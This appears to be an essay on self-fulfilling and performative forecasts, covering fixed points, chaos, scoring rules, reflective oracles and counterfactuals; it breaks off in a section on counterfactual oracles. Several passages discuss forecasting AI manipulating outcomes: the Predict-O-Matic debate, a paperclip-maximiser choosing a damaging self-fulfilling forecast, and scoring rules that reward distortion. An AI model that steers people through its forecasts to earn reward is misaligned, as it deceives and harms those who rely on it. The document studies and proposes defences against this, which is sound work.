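For forecasts of many numbers at once, such as the prices of a thousand goods, the proof uses L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It states that a continuous function from a set to itself has a fixed point if the set is a closed, bounded and convex part of ordinary n-dimensional space. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem fails if we drop any of these conditions. A quarter turn of a flat ring moves every point, because the ring has a hole and so isn't convex. Adding 1 moves every number on the number line, which is unbounded. Halving moves every number in the set of numbers above 0 and up to 1,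 because the set is missing its boundary point, 0.

Votes come in whole numbers, so a real F moves in jumps. If a million voters each change their minds at a different point, the jumps are small and some forecast will be right to within a vote. But if half of them switch at the same point, F can jump by hundreds of thousands of votes, and there may be no accurate forecast to publish.

The forecaster also has to know F, which is a harder problem. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) notes that the price in Grunberg and Modigliani's market depends on what suppliers expect, which depends on how far they believe the forecast. The forecaster therefore needs to know every equation of the market and how far suppliers believe its forecasts. In the election example, if the bandwagon effect were only half as strong as the forecaster thought, announcing 60%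 would produce 57.5%. In 1964, Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's idea to farm prices, which tend to swing because farmers plant according to the price they expect. The swings died out under suitable conditions when public forecasts were perfect, but the price never reached equilibrium when they were imperfect.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope in some situations. Some people in it are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. Others are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations when those expectations turn out to be wrong. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone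 believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, and the main obstacle is getting people to believe it.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no statistically correct forecast unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Giving the box a probability

The box with crossed wires has F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 0, so F has no fixed point. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the box allows no values between 0 and 1.

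Suppose the forecaster may instead announce a probability p that the box will do 1. If the box responds by doing 1 with probability F(p) = 1 − p, then F is continuous, and announcing 1/2 is self-consistent. A deterministic box could produce the same long-run frequency by running the tent map and doing 1 whenever the current x is above p. For almost every starting value, x is above p on a fraction 1 − p of the steps in the long run.

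A simpler box does 1 if p is at most 1/2 and 0 if p is higher. F then jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal. For example, announcing 1/2 makes the box do 1 every time. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the box "0" or "1", an onlooker can correctly say that the box will do 1 half the time. So announcing a probability helps only if something smooths out the jump, such as chance in the box's response or in the forecaster's choice.

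### A forecast that nudges the tent map

Suppose a forecaster announces a number p between 0 and 1 as the forecast of the tent map's state n steps from now, and the announcement changes the present state from x₀ to x₀ + εp, with coupling ε = 10⁻⁶. Let F(p) be the state n steps later. Chaos makes F steep, but F is still continuous and stays between 0 and 1, so a self-consistent forecast, with F(p) = p, exists for every n.

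Whether the forecaster can find it depends on the slope of F. The map doubles small differences at every step, so this slope has size ε·2ⁿ.

| Steps ahead | Size of slope | Self-consistent forecasts | Does repeated revision find one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | Yes, almost at once |
| 19 | 0.52 | 1 | Yes, gradually |
| 20 | 1.05 | At least 1 | No |
| 30 | 1,074 | About a thousand | No |
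| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹² | About a trillion | No |

With x₀ = 0.300 and n = 19, a forecaster that ignores the nudge announces 0.400, and the outcome is 0.610. If it works this out before publishing, it can revise the draft to 0.610, which would produce 0.720. Further revisions give 0.777 and 0.808, and the drafts settle at 0.841, which comes true if published. Each revision roughly halves the remaining error.

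At n = 20 the only self-consistent forecast is 0.586, and repeated revision moves drafts away from it. A draft of 0.600 would produce 0.571, which would produce 0.601, and the error grows by about 5% each time. The drafts must stay between 0 and 1, so they end up varying chaotically.

By n = 30 the graph of F zigzags between 0 and 1 more than a thousand times, crossing the diagonal on nearly every stroke. The forecaster can still find a crossing by another method. It takes one p for which F(p) is too high and another for which it is too low, tries the value halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the change occurs. About fourteen halvings are enough to bring the outcome within 0.1 of the forecast. But the forecaster then has to state the answer to four decimal places, because rounding it to two could change the outcome completely. (If only two decimals are allowed, it could test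 all 101 possible announcements, and about twenty should come within 0.1 by luck.)

All this assumes that the forecaster can calculate F, which requires knowing x₀ to within about 10⁻¹⁰ for 30 steps and about 10⁻¹⁹ for 60 steps. Self-consistent forecasts therefore still exist at horizons far too long for the forecaster to find them. At 30 steps, a forecaster that does know x₀ precisely enough can choose roughly what value to announce and still be right, because there is a self-consistent forecast within 0.002 of any number between 0 and 1. For example, it could correctly announce a value near 0.25 or one near 0.75.

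### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a general theory of repeated revision, which they called performative prediction. A forecaster puts a statistical model into use, people react to it, and the forecaster trains the next model on the resulting data. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, changes what applicants report about themselves. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces yields the same model.

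Retraining settles if people's reactions are weak enough. Let s be the greatest distance the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty for the model's errors, and training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Let β be the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data move, and γ the smallest rate at which that slope changes as the model moves. The condition is

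ρ = sβ/γ < 1

Two models a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most sd. At the best fit to the first set of data, switching to the second set changes the slope of the average loss by at most βsd. The slope rises at a rate of at least γ as the model moves away from its best fit, so the two best fits are at most βsd/γ, or ρd, apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, and when ρ is below 1, every starting model ends up at the same stable one. For a single number and a squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of F, which was 0.5 in the election and 0.52 in the tent map at 19 steps. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results on retraining language models that are consistent with this condition.

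Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model, even approximately, becomes as hard just past the threshold ρ = 1 as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a problem with no known fast general method. A stable model usually still exists, by Brouwer's theorem, if the data change continuously with the model. The more accurate the answer has to be, the closer to ρ = 1 the difficulty begins. This resembles the change in the tent map between steps 19 and 20, but the problem here is harder because repeated halving, which works for one number, does not carry over to models with many parameters.

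The reaction to a forecast can also change abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. Some public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that the real chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff and is higher for pupils just below it than for those just above. The paper also gives an example equivalent to the box with a switch at 1/2, where no stable forecast exists and retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

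They choose at random from all the models produced during training. They use a "no-regret" method, which in the long run does nearly as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. They proved that the resulting mixture is approximately stable however people react, without assuming continuity or a small ρ. With the switched box, the forecaster can retrain on all past outcomes instead of just the latest. If the first outcome is 1, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2, while the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1.

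This is weaker than a self-consistent forecast. No single forecast would have done better on those outcomes, but each one is still wrong by about a half. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) had proved a related result about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The 1954 papers showed that forecasts correct on average exist, but not how to find them. Perdomo showed that a forecaster who randomises can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes.

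Calibration is a weak requirement, though. A forecaster who stays near 1/2 looks perfectly calibrated on the switched box if the checker groups forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501 together. A checker who separates them will see that the box outputs 1 after every 0.500 and 0 after every 0.501. Perdomo proved that a calibrated forecast can even be the worst available. Suppose an event happens with the probability that the forecaster announces. Announcing 1/2 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the outcome, while announcing 0 or 1 would always be right.

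All these methods learn how people react from data on people who may be unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing users behave as predicted while potential users do the opposite. Data from the existing users would then confirm a forecast that is wrong about most people. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and finds that the more a forecaster changes the world, the less it can learn from it.

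### When the forecasters create the chaos

Several forecasters can destabilise an outcome that any one of them could forecast alone. Suppose each forecaster announces the last outcome as its forecast of the next, and each announcement lowers the next outcome by 0.4 times the number announced. With one forecaster, an error shrinks to 0.4 of its size each round and soon disappears, but with three forecasters it grows by a factor of 1.2 each round.

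*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses a more realistic version in which the forecasters adjust their models gradually. Its example is a group of hedge funds whose trades move the price they are trying to predict, with each fund's influence depending on its capital. If the funds adjust slowly enough, their forecasts converge on the only stable combination. But for any fixed speed of adjustment, chaos appears once their total influence is large enough, and a single forecaster with enough influence can cause it alone.

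The paper proves that the model is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense: there are uncountably many starting points for which any two of the resulting paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close but always separate again. This does not guarantee that most starting points behave this way. Still, the price in this model responds linearly to the forecasts, so the chaos comes entirely from the forecasters' attempts to learn. The funds fail to reach the stable combination of forecasts, even though it exists throughout.

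### Which true forecast?

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose among them. Ismael gives an extreme example, the counterpart to the question that no machine can answer correctly. A machine is asked, "Is the answer that you are about to display 'yes'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be correct, so the machine can give either. If its answer affects other things, it can choose the answer based on those effects.

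Ismael thinks that a decision is a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind. Other people may struggle to predict what you will decide, but you can't be wrong about what you have decided. You can still be wrong about whether you will carry it out. Ismael therefore says that decisions feed into predictions without being limited by them. This explains well how deciding differs from forecasting the weather, but it gives a forecaster no rule for choosing a forecast when other people will bear the consequences.

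A bank run shows what is at stake. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability becomes

F(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the newspaper revises its drafts until they settle, a first draft of 59% leads to 10% and a first draft of 61% leads to 90%. The newspaper could honestly publish either final forecast, but one of them would probably ruin the bank.

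Abram Demski's story about a forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, started an online argument about whether such a machine would seek out self-fulfilling forecasts without being asked to. Sceptics replied that the machine can't use a forecast as data before it has finished making it, and that its model of the world might treat the machine itself as just another object, "the box on the desk". Others argued that if forecasts influence the data that later test them, training favours versions of the machine whose forecasts come true. For example, a person who often does what the machine predicts becomes more predictable, the machine learns the pattern, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular still.

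The sceptics are probably right about a machine trained only on old records and then left unchanged, since its forecasts never affected its training data. The second argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning from people who read its forecasts, because this amounts to retraining. Neither argument explains which self-fulfilling forecast the machine would choose. One participant imagined a paperclip-maximising machine that would choose whichever self-fulfilling answer led to the most paperclips. Asked whether someone's digital records will survive, it would give the lowest probability that would still prove accurate, so that the owner would print everything out.

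### Paying for accuracy can reward distortion

A natural remedy is to reward the forecaster for accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The quadratic rule, for example, charges a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. But if the forecast changes the probability of the event to F, the expected penalty is

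(p − F)² + F(1 − F)

The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster with influence can reduce it by making the event more predictable. A reader of the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggested that the incentives to reduce both terms might explain human overconfidence. If confidence makes success more likely, people can benefit from being somewhat more confident than the facts justify.

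Here is what the quadratic rule does in the bank example:

| Announced probability | Actual probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-paid forecast is that a run is certain. It is false, and it causes a run in about 95% of cases.

Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, a different forecast can score better. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the true belief scores better than anything else), even if the forecast has only mild influence on the outcome. Under fairly general assumptions about how the forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common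 in their simulations. They also showed that scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small for events with two possible outcomes if the forecaster's influence is limited, but that this is impossible for events with three or more.

Training can avoid the distortion if the calculation of how to improve a forecast ignores the forecaster's influence on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson study this approach in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Under the quadratic rule, if we hold F fixed while varying p, the slope of the expected penalty is 2(p − F). Training then stops only when p = F(p), except perhaps at 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets also lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so.

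*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters instead. If each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rival's, making the event easier to predict raises both scores equally and so increases neither reward.

These methods remove the reward for distorting a forecast, but more than one forecast may be self-consistent. In the bank example, training that ignores the newspaper's influence can still settle at either 10% or 90%. Someone has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy, or check beforehand that only one forecast is self-consistent and that it is acceptable.

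### Forecasters that forecast each other

When forecasters try to predict one another, each forecast depends on all the others. Reflective oracles make such forecasts consistent. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the same device. In the definition given by *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), the user supplies a program M and a probability q. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than q, and 0 if that probability is less than q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

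Suppose that M queries the oracle about whether M itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, M would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, M would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. To be consistent, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/2. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

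This again gives the equation p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. The oracle gets the probability right, but in every run M still outputs the opposite of the answer it received. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for every question about every such program that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues then applied the oracle to games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were ordinary deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent. Players who consult a reflective oracle each play heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such players always reach a Nash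 equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle produces it. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle therefore determines which self-consistent forecast comes true.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of agents that predict themselves. Like an ordinary learning agent, an agent in this theory predicts how its surroundings will respond to each action, but it also predicts its own actions, and its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain it. It gives each hypothesis a probability, which it updates as it observes what happens. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the true probabilities. Several such agents can then predict one another consistently, even though each one's behaviour depends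 on what it expects the others to do.

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. An agent that considers every computable universe is not itself computable, so it would not consider a universe that contains itself. If every program has access to the same reflective oracle, the agent can also consider universes that contain itself and other agents like it. Its Solomonoff prior gives more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe.

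These agents expect others like them to behave as they do, because a universe is shorter to describe when its agents are similar. Meulemans and colleagues apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates, whereas standard game theory recommends betrayal.

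No computer can run these agents, because a Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, and so is an oracle that covers every program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a weaker standard, limit computability, which lets a program keep revising each answer as long as it eventually stops, even if nobody can tell which revision is the last. A forecaster with a deadline can't wait for the final answer. The theory shows that agents can predict themselves and each other without contradiction, but a real machine would have to approximate them. The theory doesn't guarantee that the machine's forecasts would be self-consistent by the deadline.

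## What would have happened if the forecast had been different?

A newspaper that publishes a 10% chance of a bank run never finds out what would have happened if it had published 60%. To choose between the two forecasts, it needed to know how readers would react to each, but they read only one. So F(p) is the outcome that actually follows when p is the published forecast, and for every other p it is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the newspaper had published p instead.

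A forecaster inside the system needs counterfactuals to compare the forecasts it could announce. After the announcement, it needs them again to judge its influence. That influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had announced nothing, and the forecaster can observe only what happened.

Repeated trials help a little. The newspaper could toss a coin every month to decide whether to publish the forecast, then compare the months when it did with the months when it didn't. That would measure the average effect of publishing, but not the effect in any particular month. In a chaotic system, one month is also a poor guide to what would have happened in another, since no two start from exactly the same state.

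### Changing one thing in a determined world

If the world is deterministic, its laws and earlier state determined the forecast, so a different forecast would have required different laws or a different past.

The philosopher David Lewis allowed a small violation of the laws of nature. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2025) gives his rule that "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed looking only at the most similar world in which A happens. Lewis objected that there may be ties. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, for example, both could have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world.

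Lewis also ranked the criteria for how similar a world is to ours. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of our laws of nature. The second is matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The closest world in which the newspaper prints 60% is therefore exactly like ours until shortly before printing. Then a small miracle happens, perhaps a few neurons in the editor's brain firing in violation of our laws, and the laws hold from then on.

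If we allow one miracle, it is hard to rule out others. Suppose President Nixon had pressed a working button that launches nuclear missiles. There would surely have been a war, but a world in which a second small miracle stopped the signal in the wire would be much more like ours. Lewis answered that this world would still not match ours exactly, because pressing the button would have left a fingerprint, a click and a memory. In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers banning miracles from the closest worlds whenever the supposition is compatible with the laws. The laws then hold throughout, but the past must have been different all the way back.

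Chaos makes the changed past easier to accept. For x in the tent map to be 0.1 higher at step 20, it would have needed to differ by only about a ten-millionth at the start, and nobody would have noticed so small a difference. But chaos also creates a problem for both approaches. Many different misfirings, or slightly different pasts, would have led the editor to print 60%. Their consequences would be similar for a while and then diverge, and neither approach gives a reason to choose one over the others.

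The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyzes counterfactuals by changing a model instead of a world. The model has an equation for how each variable depends on the others. An intervention replaces the forecast's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) explains that a counterfactual in Pearl's framework starts from an observation of what happened and takes three steps. For example, the candidate from the previous section gains half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Suppose the newspaper announced 55% and the candidate won 58%.

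1. Infer the background from the observation. The forecast added 2.5 points, so the candidate's support without it was 55.5%.
2. Set the forecast to the value in question, say 60%.
3. Calculate the result, which is 55.5 + 5 = 60.5%.

Without the first step, the calculation instead answers what Pearl calls an interventional question, about what announcing 60% does in general, whatever the background. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) gives an example of how such readings differ. Someone has tossed a coin and it came up heads, and the claim is that if someone had tossed it, it would have come up heads. The claim is true under one recent theory, which the paper considers closer to Lewis's. It is false in the paper's own framework, where an outside intervention forces the toss and nothing guarantees heads.

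In a chaotic system, hindsight can make Pearl's first step very precise. Suppose a forecaster watches the tent map for 40 steps, notes which side of 1/2 the value is on each time, and measures the last value to within a millionth. Working backwards halves the uncertainty at every step, so the forecaster can infer the starting value to within about 10⁻¹⁸. If it also knows exactly how much each announcement would push x, it can calculate, to within a millionth, the value a different announcement would have produced at step 40. It could have forecast only 16 steps ahead with the same instrument. Nobody can do the same calculation for the atmosphere, because nobody knows its rule exactly or can keep such a complete record of it.

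### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that nearly all ordinary claims about what would have happened are false because of chance. If coin tosses are truly a matter of chance, nothing about the world settles how a coin that was never tossed would have landed. It is therefore false that it would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails.

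Hájek argues that any chance of failure, however small, makes a "would" claim false. Suppose instead that a high enough chance of success were sufficient, so that a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails would have landed heads. If the coin were tossed 100 million times, the same standard would imply that every toss would land heads, and so that there would be no tails. But the chance of no tails is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the standard also implies that there would be at least one. A stricter standard leads to the same contradiction with a longer series of tosses. Quantum mechanics gives almost everything some chance of failing to happen. For example, a cue ball could tunnel through the ball it was about to hit. Hájek therefore maintains that ordinary counterfactuals are false, though he accepts that people are usually right to assert them.

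Determinism doesn't settle what would have happened. In the article on similarity, Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington's point that deterministic laws yield an outcome only from a complete description, which "if you had tossed the coin" doesn't provide. "If I had announced about 0.6" is also incomplete. In the tent map with a coupling of ε = 10⁻⁶, announcements between 0.595 and 0.605 lead to starting values spread over a range of 10⁻⁸. By step 27 that range covers the whole interval, so the supposition doesn't narrow down the outcome at all.

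Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, calls the argument that most counterfactuals are false simple and powerful, but acknowledges that few philosophers accept its conclusion. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, avoids the conclusion by positing basic, unobservable "counterfacts" about what would have happened. Others hold that how an untossed coin would have landed is unsettled, which doesn't mean that every claim about it is false.

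A forecaster can mostly stay out of this dispute, because Hájek's argument doesn't refute claims about chances, such as the claim that if someone had tossed a fair coin, the chance of heads would have been a half. Hájek wants to use such chances in place of similarity between worlds, and the bank's F(p) already has the right form, since it gives the probability of a run after each announcement. The newspaper couldn't use unobservable counterfacts even if they existed.

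### A different history with the same odds

Chaos can make a later event depend on an earlier one without changing its probability. Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, shows this with the baker's map, which imitates kneading dough. A point in a unit square has a horizontal position x and a vertical position y. Each step flattens the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left:

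(x, y) becomes (2x, y/2) if x is less than 1/2, and (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise.

Park asks which starting points end up in the top half of the square after n steps, and colours them blue. After one step, these are the points that started in the right half. In general, a point ends up in the top half exactly when the nth binary digit of x is 1, so the blue points form vertical stripes, each 1/2ⁿ wide.

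At n = 2 there are two blue stripes, from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1. Someone who can place the point only roughly can still control the result. A point anywhere between 0.05 and 0.20 leads to the bottom half, and one anywhere between 0.30 and 0.45 leads to the top half.

At n = 11 there are 1,024 blue stripes, each about 0.0005 wide. Moving any starting point sideways by exactly one stripe's width changes where it ends up. But the regions from 0.05 to 0.20 and from 0.30 to 0.45 are now each half blue, to within 0.2 percentage points, so choosing between them makes almost no difference to the chance of landing on blue.

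Park applies this to a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil a month before a tornado in Texas. With the rest of the atmosphere held fixed, the butterfly could have flapped or kept still in many slightly different ways. Practically the same tiny fraction of each group leads to a tornado at that place and time, so the flap does not change the tornado's probability. But if the butterfly had not flapped, the tornado very probably would not have happened, because any change that long before makes the later weather effectively a new random draw, and tornadoes are rare. Sunshine in the Sahara would probably have happened anyway, because it is common.

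When one event doesn't affect another's probability, it is usually because the first makes no difference to the second at all. In a later version of *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park compares the flap with a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down. The tornado comes however the person sneezes, and even if they don't. The flap doesn't change the tornado's odds either, but that is because the tornado is far too sensitive to it. Statistics on flaps, sneezes and tornadoes would not distinguish the two cases.

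Mixing alone doesn't quite prove Park's claim. The baker's map is mixing, but a vertical line of points in it shrinks at every step and never spreads over the square. If flapping changed the atmosphere only in directions in which differences shrink, its effects would die out. Park replies that the equations of such systems link all the variables, so a difference in one quickly spreads to the others. In a simulation of Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid, a line of starting states that differed in only one variable spread out over all the states the system normally visits.

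Unlike the tent map, the baker's map can run backwards, so it is a better test of a changed past. If we move a point sideways and trace both histories back, the gap between them halves at every step, and the two pasts become indistinguishable. If we move it upwards, the gap doubles at every step back, until the details of the two pasts have nothing in common. A small change in the present may therefore require almost no change in the distant past or a thorough one, depending on the direction of the change.

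A forecast that nobody reads affects the weather much as the flap of a butterfly's wings does. Printing it disturbs the air, which changes where tornadoes strike a month later, but doesn't make them any more or less likely.

### Did the butterfly cause the tornado?

The forecast did not cause the later weather according to theories in which causes raise the probability of their effects. It did according to Lewis's 1973 theory, in which an effect would not have happened without its cause, provided it is enough that the effect very probably would not have happened. In the theory Lewis proposed in 2000, one event influences another if changing the details of the first would change the details of the second. By that standard, almost everything in the weather a month ago helped to cause almost everything in the weather now.

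People argued about the same question under a forum post called *Does butterfly affect?* Its author, who works on complex systems, compared the butterfly to a speck of dust that makes a pot of supercooled water freeze. Supercooled water is still liquid below its freezing point. In a dusty room, another speck would have frozen the pot a moment later, so it is odd to call the first one the cause. The author argued that we should likewise consider all the ways the weather might have gone, given constant small disturbances from space and quantum noise, and ask how much the flap changes the odds. It changes them too little to stand out from the noise. The author attributed this method to Pearl.

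One reader answered that Pearl's counterfactuals instead remove the butterfly and hold everything else fixed, and that by this test a flap can cause a large change in the weather. The reader compared chaos to adding up a long list of numbers and checking whether the total is odd. Changing any one number from odd to even changes the answer, so every number is a cause, and the only mistake is to single one out as more important than the rest. When the author insisted that Pearl compares a disturbance with all the others that might have occurred, the reader replied that this would be an interventional analysis, not a counterfactual one.

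The reader was right about Pearl's terms, and the author was right that the flap doesn't change the odds. Another reader objected that "noise" is only a name for influences nobody has calculated, and that a good enough predictor could learn something from the flap. That is true in a deterministic world, but the predictor would also have to track every other wingbeat on Earth.

Park thinks the question has no correct answer. In everyday life, an event that makes a difference to another usually does so predictably, so people never had to decide whether "cause" requires predictability as well. Park borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a tribe that uses the word "glug" for methane, the explosive gas in its marsh. If a member of the tribe comes across acetylene, another explosive gas, and calls it glug, nothing in the tribe's past use of the word makes this right or wrong.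 Park's view fits the forum exchange, in which the two main participants agreed about the physics but disagreed about what to call it. Over short periods the word "cause" still works, and a meteorologist can truthfully say that warm air from the Gulf of Mexico helped to cause the tornado.

A forecaster deciding what to announce should consider the odds of different outcomes, since it can't aim for a particular history beyond the prediction horizon. Its announcement almost always makes a difference to what happens later, but the same is true of everything else in the system.

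### When the forecaster can deduce its own answer

A forecaster with access to its own code may be able to prove that it will print 0. The supposition "if I print 1" then contradicts something it has proved. Conditional probability doesn't help, because the probability of a bank run given that it prints 1 is the probability of both together divided by the probability of printing 1, which gives 0/0. The orthodox view of counterfactuals with impossible suppositions, which Williamson defends in *Counterpossibles*, doesn't help either. It counts all of them as true, including both "printing 1 would save the bank" and "printing 1 would ruin the bank".

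Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with the five-and-ten problem. An agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and tries to get as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its small world, and it searches for a proof of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the 5, even though this rule seems safe.

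The trouble comes from this sentence, P: "If the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0." If the agent finds a proof of P, its rule makes it take the 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. The agent therefore eventually finds a proof of P and takes the 5. It has made no logical error, and thinking for longer would not change its choice.

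A forecaster could go wrong in the same way. It might avoid printing 1 because it has proved that printing 1 would lead to disaster, even though the proof works only because the forecaster doesn't print 1.

Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't reliably solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be damaged. If it turns left for this reason, its reasoning is faulty. Lewis's small miracle has a similar weakness, because it makes a machine print something that its program does not produce. If two weather services ran identical programs on identical data, a miracle in one machine would change only that service's forecast, but a different answer from the program itself would change both.

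The agent can instead try each action at random now and then, and learn from the results. But people may react differently to an unpredictable action than to a settled habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an applicant that steals as a policy. Likewise, a newspaper that sometimes printed random forecasts would learn how readers respond to random forecasts, but readers may respond differently to its usual ones.

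In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of this part of the survey, Vladimir Nesov describes a rule that if the agent ever proves it will take a certain action, it does something else. This is called the chicken rule, and it makes the agent a counterpredictive device for its own proofs. As long as its proofs are reliable, the agent can never prove in advance which note it will take, so it can't rule out either option. Garrabrant adds that, given enough time, such an agent will prove that taking the 5 gets it 5 and taking the 10 gets it 10.

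Another commenter rejected the question, arguing that an agent that takes the $5 is a different agent from one that takes the $10, so someone who knows they will take the $10 has no other action to consider. On this view, counterfactuals exist only in an agent's incomplete model of the world, and a complete model of a deterministic universe would contain only one history. Demski and Garrabrant reply that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because people use them to make good decisions and nobody can yet say exactly how.

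The view seems right about where counterfactuals are, at least in a deterministic world, but it doesn't make them all equally good. F(p) is part of a model in which the announcement is an input that anyone could set. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most of the work in building such a model is dividing the world into an agent and everything else, with a gap where any agent could go. A forecaster that prints its answer can make this division easily by modelling the effect of printing each digit, and it can test the model on past announcements. The heat from its own computation is harder to model, because the forecaster would have to specify which different calculation would have led to the other digit.

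### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

A forecaster can avoid comparing announcements by instead predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes such a machine, called a counterfactual oracle, to stop a very capable AI from manipulating people through its answers.

The machine writes down a forecast, o, of some quantity such as a company's profit. Then a random process occasionally triggers an erasure. In an erasure nobody ever sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the machine for accuracy. The rest of the time the machine gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast. The reward is

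R = I × S

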